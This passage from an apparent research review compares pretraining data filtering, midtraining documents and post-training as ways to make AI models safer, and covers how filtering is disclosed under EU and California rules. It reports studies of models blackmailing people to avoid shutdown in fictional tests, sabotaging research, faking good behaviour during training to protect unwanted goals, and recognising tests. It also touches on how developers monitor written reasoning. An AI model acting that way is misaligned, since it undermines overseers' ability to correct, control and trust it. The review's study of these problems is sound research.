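- **Other information about processing.** This section is optional, and OpenAI entered "N/A".

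Illegal content overlaps only slightly with what safety researchers want to filter. Sexual images of children are illegal, but a published paper on how a virus spreads is usually lawful, and so is a story about an evil AI. The second section therefore doesn't cover the kinds of filtering whose costs researchers have measured. The third section would have been a natural place to describe them. No part of the form covers the share of text removed, the accuracy of a classifier, or the effect on capability or compute.

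Regulators can learn more than the public. The Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they curated the data, including by filtering, and the EU's AI Office can request it. Officials might be able to use it to check claims about filtering, but it doesn't help customers or outside researchers, and the Act doesn't specifically require developers to report how much capability was lost to filtering.

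California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026, AlgeriaTech reports. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. This comes closer to covering safety filtering than the public EU form does, because a developer that filters for safety has to acknowledge some processing and its purpose. But a sentence as general as "filtered for quality and safety" might be enough, and the law doesn't require developers to disclose how much they filtered or what effect it had.

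Laws on catastrophic risk could also lead developers to disclose more about filtering. Anthropic writes that it has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks. If a developer relied on a filter to argue that its model was safe to release, it would have to give some evidence that the filter worked. However, Anthropic lists other protections in the summary of chemical and biological risks in its September card: classifiers that screen use in real time, access controls, a bug bounty, rapid responses to new attacks, and security against theft of the weights. The list doesn't include pretraining filters, so Anthropic's argument for release doesn't depend on them.

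### The Data Safety Report Card

When Maini and colleagues released SafeLM, they proposed a voluntary standard under which anyone who publishes a pretraining dataset should also publish a Data Safety Report Card. One of the report card's two parts is a chart showing how much of a sample of the data falls at each safety score from 0 (safe) to 5.

The second part gives the frequency of harmful content per million tokens in each component of the training mix. Maini and colleagues combined two existing lists of harms into 14 categories, wrote a set of telltale phrases for each, and counted the phrases with Infini-gram, a tool that searches very large bodies of text quickly. As a check, they compared the counts with the safety scores and found fewer of the phrases in the data scored as safer. Rewriting the harmful pages reduced the counts further.

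The card would be cheap for a developer to produce, because a filter already assigns a score to much of the text. It would also let a buyer compare two versions of one dataset. But it has several weaknesses as a way to judge a claim about a finished model:

- The scores depend on the classifier. Two developers with different classifiers could report very different charts for the same text, so the cards are comparable only if everyone uses the same one. Maini and colleagues did release theirs.
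- Phrase counts ignore context. A news report on a fraud case and a guide to committing fraud may contain the same phrases.
- A single card describes the text after curation. To show what a filter did, the developer would need to publish a second card for the text before it.
- Neither part covers the model. The card doesn't show whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, what it lost in other subjects, or how much compute the curation took.

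The card was also designed for harmful text, so readers would learn little from it about a method that adds good examples. A corpus with 1% of its documents about well-behaved AI would score nearly the same as one without them.

### Figures that would let outsiders judge a claim

A few figures would fill most of these gaps:

- **The share of tokens removed, for each topic and training stage.** A share of documents can mislead if the flagged documents are unusually long, as they seem to have been in *Deep Ignorance*.
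- **The classifier's precision and recall on ordinary web pages, at the threshold the developer used.** Accuracy alone is uninformative when harmful pages are rare.
- **The scores on the removed topic, with and without the filter.** The developer should take these from an ablation and give the size of the models, the number of runs and the score expected from guessing.
- **The change in loss on neighbouring subjects and on general text.** It should come from the same ablation and have a margin of error.
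- **The compute for the filter and for the whole training run.** The developer should give GPU-hours as well as FLOPs.

For an open-weight model, the developer should add how much retraining it takes to restore the missing knowledge.

The second figure matters because a classifier with high accuracy can still remove mostly harmless pages. If 1% of pages are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones, then out of 10,000 pages it flags 95 dangerous ones and 495 harmless ones. The developer could truthfully call the classifier 95% accurate, even though 84% of the pages it removes are harmless. Given the share of pages removed (5.9%) and the precision (16%), a reader could see that the filter was removing a good deal of useful text.

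A developer that filters its text should already have the first two figures and the compute used for the filter, so publishing them would take almost no work. Only the comparisons of loss and scores require extra training. Even without those comparisons, outsiders could tell a broad filter from a narrow one, and an accurate classifier from a crude one. They could then estimate the likely drop in capability from the published experiments on similar filters.

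## Dividing safety effort between pretraining and post-training

Every developer of an AI assistant needs post-training, so the question is where additional compute and staff time would improve safety most. For limiting dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model, the best use is probably a narrow filter on the pretraining data. For shaping behaviour, it is usually improving the post-training data and adding a small set of documents just before post-training. Both conclusions are judgements, because the closest comparisons of the two stages use the same training text but do not equalise compute.

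Researchers disagree about whether robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) put this question to forum readers in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*. Paolo Bova leaned towards yes, but thought post-training might be enough if the pretraining was fairly neutral. Max Clarke considered such intervention neither necessary nor sufficient. Michael Dickens called it the wrong question, expecting no current method to work. A few comments can't show how common each view is, and two of the organisers do research on midtraining.

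### Arguments for more work on pretraining

Maini and colleagues want developers to build safety in from the start, because unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. In tests where they acted on their own with tools, they seem to have fallen back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

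But the same researchers removed most of this behaviour with better post-training data. A fault that comes from pretraining may still take the least effort to fix in post-training.

Tice and colleagues also argue that post-training might fail to remove some goals. A capable model that recognises it is in training, and already has a goal its developers don't want, might behave well so that training doesn't change the goal. The developers would then see nothing to correct. A base model that already tends to behave well may be less likely to pick up such a goal early in post-training and protect it. Work on pretraining could therefore be worthwhile even if post-training alone reached the same test scores.

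That last point also makes the argument hard to test, since ordinary scores wouldn't show the benefit. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how goals form in language models, and their models were too weak to fake good behaviour. An unwanted goal could also come from post-training itself, if reinforcement learning rewards cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would prevent that. The argument requires only that the improvement come before post-training starts. Adding documents in midtraining meets that condition with much less compute, so the argument supports doing that about as well as it supports changing the whole corpus.

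Another argument for safety work in pretraining is that it is neglected, so easy discoveries may remain. Tice and colleagues say that pretraining's role in shaping a model's dispositions is understudied. This argument was more convincing in January 2026 than it is now. By September, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* described midtraining for alignment as an increasingly active field. Changes early in pretraining are still neglected, but partly because each test takes a full training run, which means fewer discoveries per dollar.

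The durability argument for filtering pretraining data is much stronger for knowledge than for behaviour. For knowledge, filters have withstood retraining better than post-training safeguards have. The best counterargument is that an attacker who can find the missing text needs little compute to retrain the model on it.

### Arguments for keeping the weight on post-training

Developers can revise post-training much faster than pretraining. A 2026 grant proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding, budgets 10,000 hours on H200 chips to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, and 55 hours for a round of post-training. On a machine with eight chips, pretraining would take about seven weeks and cost $30,000 at the proposal's price of $3 per chip-hour, while the post-training round would take about seven hours and cost $165. These are planned figures, and the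 gap is smaller for frontier models with long reinforcement learning, though their developers can still repeat a late fine-tuning step quickly.

Being able to change a model's behavior quickly matters because policies change. A company that decides its model should answer more questions about drugs can rewrite its post-training examples and repeat post-training. If it had put documents about the old policy into pretraining, the base model would still have learned from them. The best approach is to use pretraining for principles the company doesn't expect to change, such as honesty, and post-training for detailed rules.

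Post-training also targets behaviour directly, and the quality of its data can matter more than the quantity. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. They then tried several kinds of training data:

| Added training data | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
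| 30 million tokens of the assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the assistant reasoning about its values | 3% |
| The same approach with 85 million tokens | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The last two rows differ by one step in data preparation, but their rates are 1% and 19%. Spending staff time on better examples may therefore help more than moving the same examples to another stage.

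Training on scenarios like those in a test can also hide a problem. It reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later Claude models. Training on the advice data led to better results on the audit, probably because it taught reasons instead of responses to one kind of test.

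The remaining argument is that post-training overrides earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, fine-tuning on only 45,000 tokens (80,000 by another count in the same paper) reversed the effect of 190 million tokens of midtraining documents, a dataset thousands of times larger. Changing the mix of fine-tuning examples also had more effect than adding midtraining text.

A second experiment in the same paper used an invented version of Python. The midtraining documents covered eight unusual rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the other four rules less often, so midtraining did not reliably make up for gaps in the fine-tuning examples.

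These results favour post-training but also show a weakness in it. If a small number of examples can undo a good tendency, a few bad ones that slip into the post-training data can too, and more midtraining text would give little protection. A developer should probably put some of its next effort into checking that nothing in its post-training rewards the wrong behaviour.

### The closest comparisons of the two stages

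*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* has the best-controlled test of timing. The models given reflections early and late were trained to predict exactly the same text. The late model also processed many documents again as context, so it probably used slightly more compute. The early model still followed the written principles better. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while models with late or no reflections ranked learning and creativity highest.

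This compares early with late pretraining, though, and does not show whether the same effort in post-training would have done better. Adding safety examples to fine-tuning barely changed the results on moral dilemmas, but those examples were mostly about harmful requests. Examples about dilemmas might have worked better.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a model trained on 3,000 documents scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% for instruction tuning. However, the test has only 26 questions, and the researchers wrote it themselves. Even if the documents and the instruction-tuning conversations covered the same content, the two methods could use different amounts of compute, because documents and conversations on the same subject can differ greatly in length.

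Kutasov and colleagues compared formats more directly by converting documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of principles for Claude, into conversations. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less than models trained on the conversations. The advantage was less clear on open-ended questions, which test behaviour more than recall. This suggests using documents to teach a model its principles and conversations to teach it how to apply them.

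They also found that the methods add to each other. Documents about the constitution, together with stories of well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This drop can't be compared with the fall from 22% to 1% in the table, because the starting models and tests were different. The benefit of the documents also persisted through reinforcement learning, but a commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a forum post about this work, points out that the reinforcement learning only rewarded harmlessness. Training that rewards completing tasks might wear the benefit away, as it seems to have done in OpenAI's experiment.

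A fair test would give one copy of a model more documents, give another copy additional safety post-training with the same compute, and then train both the same way on reasoning and long tasks. Tice and colleagues list a comparison with much more post-training as an open question. The Manifund proposal would answer part of it by replacing the safety data in post-training with an equal amount of general data and checking whether models with earlier safety training still behave well.

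### Midtraining and narrow filters

As a compromise, a developer could leave most of the pretraining text alone, filter out a few dangerous subjects, and add documents about good behaviour in midtraining. Tice and colleagues suggest a similar mix. For example, they say a developer might filter out detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Filtering out all discussion of AI would make the model a poor adviser on AI risk and a poor assistant for safety research.

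The main argument for midtraining is its lower cost. A participant in the discussion of *Claude is now alignment pretrained* reads the results of Tice and colleagues as showing that midtraining is slightly less effective than pretraining but far cheaper, and so more cost-effective. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* describes generating 137 to 258 million tokens of documents for a 120-billion-parameter model. At the Manifund proposal's listed price for Claude Sonnet 5, $10 per million output tokens, generating the larger set would cost about $2,600. The 120-billion-parameter model uses 12 billion parameters at a time, so training it on those documents and an equal amount of ordinary text would take roughly 24 H100-hours, or $70. Post-training and testing each version would cost far more.

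The strongest objection to relying on midtraining is that it may be too late to instill values. Sam and colleagues raise the possibility that safety text introduced late has only a superficial effect that later fine-tuning easily removes, though their results on timing were mixed. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the advantage of an early start on moral dilemmas was greater for the larger of the two models. If that advantage keeps growing with model size, a frontier developer would have a good reason to pay for earlier changes.

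The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that the documents could do harm, because a capable model might recognise generated articles and stories as fabricated and come to distrust its developers. This distrust might persist through post-training, though the post concedes that the evidence is weak. A developer can reduce the risk by not presenting invented events as real. Kutasov and colleagues used clearly fictional stories, which still improved behaviour.

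OpenAI raises the concern that documents about alignment might make a model better at recognising tests without making it behave better elsewhere. Better scores on fictional dilemmas would then be misleading. Developers should therefore also check how the model behaves in realistic tasks and whether it mentions being tested.

### Whether a low safety tax leads to adoption

Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if its safety tax is low. This follows if developers adopt a method when its benefit to them exceeds its cost. A lower tax would then persuade developers who were deterred by the cost, but not those who see no benefit.

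Anthropic's experience fits both parts of this claim. Kutasov and colleagues report that the company has applied their techniques, which include training on generated documents, to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The documents fit into an existing pipeline, so the tax was low. But the company began the work because it discovered that Claude 4 models would blackmail people, an embarrassing fault in a product. OpenAI's midtraining test also had a low tax, but it produced no meaningful improvement in behaviour, so there was no reason to adopt the method.

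Filters for dangerous knowledge take little compute, but they do little for the developer's customers, some of whom want the biology knowledge the filters remove. A developer who considers only compute and lost capability will prefer adding documents over filtering, even for an open-weight model whose main danger is what it knows. Developers are more likely to adopt methods that take little compute and preserve capability, but these methods may not address the largest risk.

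### How the answer depends on the developer

Anyone can fine-tune away an open-weight model's refusals, so its developer gains more from filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data than a closed model's developer does. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, close accounts and keep improving its safeguards after release. It needs the filter less, unless someone steals the weights or it plans to release them later.

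For propensities, the difference between open and closed models is smaller. Neither kind of developer can rely on training documents alone, and both can test the documents' effect in midtraining with little compute. Open-weight developers have more to gain if that effect survives other people's fine-tuning, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

A developer who starts from an existing base model can't filter the data that model was pretrained on. It can choose a base model whose developer filtered the pretraining data, or spend its effort on midtraining and post-training. The time to consider a filter is before the next pretraining run, because adding it then doesn't require an extra full-size run.

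A developer's budget matters mostly for how much testing it can do. A frontier developer can afford many small pretraining experiments, so its scarcest resources may be skilled staff and room for changes in the final training run. A small developer could use up its whole safety budget on one pretraining comparison, so it would do better to reuse a published filter and spend its money on post-training data.

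### A worked decision for two developers

Suppose two developers each plan to pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Each run costs $11.7 million at the chip speed and rental price used for the smaller experiments. One developer will release the weights, and the other will keep the model on its own servers. Each has $500,000 to spend on reducing the risk that someone uses its model to help make a biological weapon.

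The money can pay for a pretraining filter or for better post-training against such requests. For the filter, six test runs with a 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost $354,000, and processing the text would cost under $5,000 if the chips ran as fast as they do in training. The rest of the money would pay for staff and expert labels.

| Input | Open weights | Closed model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
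| Cost of the pretraining run | $11.7 million | $11.7 million | Calculated from a measured chip speed and a market price |
| Capability lost to the filter, as a share of training compute | 5% ($0.59 million) | 5% ($0.59 million) | Guess, within the range that experiments leave open |
| What the developer would pay to avoid the remaining expected harm | $20 million | $2 million | Guess; assumes the closed model's other safeguards already prevent 90% |
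| Share of that harm the filter prevents | 25% | 25% | Guess |
| Share of that harm the post-training prevents | 5% | 30% | Guess; assumes most attackers remove it from an open model |

Both projects cost the same, so the developer can compare what each is worth before that cost:

value = remaining harm × share prevented − capability lost

For the open-weight developer, the filter is worth $4.4 million (a quarter of $20 million, minus $0.59 million) and improving post-training is worth $1 million. For the closed developer, the filter loses $0.09 million and improving post-training is worth $0.6 million. With these inputs, the open-weight developer should filter and the closed developer should improve its post-training.

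The open-weight developer's decision reverses if the filter prevents less than 8% of the harm, which is plausible if the removed text is easy to find online. It also reverses if the developer would pay less than about $3 million to avoid the harm. That might well be true of a company that counts only its own likely losses, even if the harm to everyone else were far larger.

The closed developer's guess about the chance that someone steals the weights is the one most likely to reverse its decision. A thief could fine-tune away the post-training and would avoid the other safeguards, so the open-weight developer's figures would then apply. With a 5% capability loss, the filter becomes the better choice once the chance of theft exceeds 17%. That threshold would be about 5% if the loss were 1%, and about 45% if it were 15%. The developer can use small training runs to estimate the capability loss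 more precisely, but it has no comparable way to measure the chance of theft.
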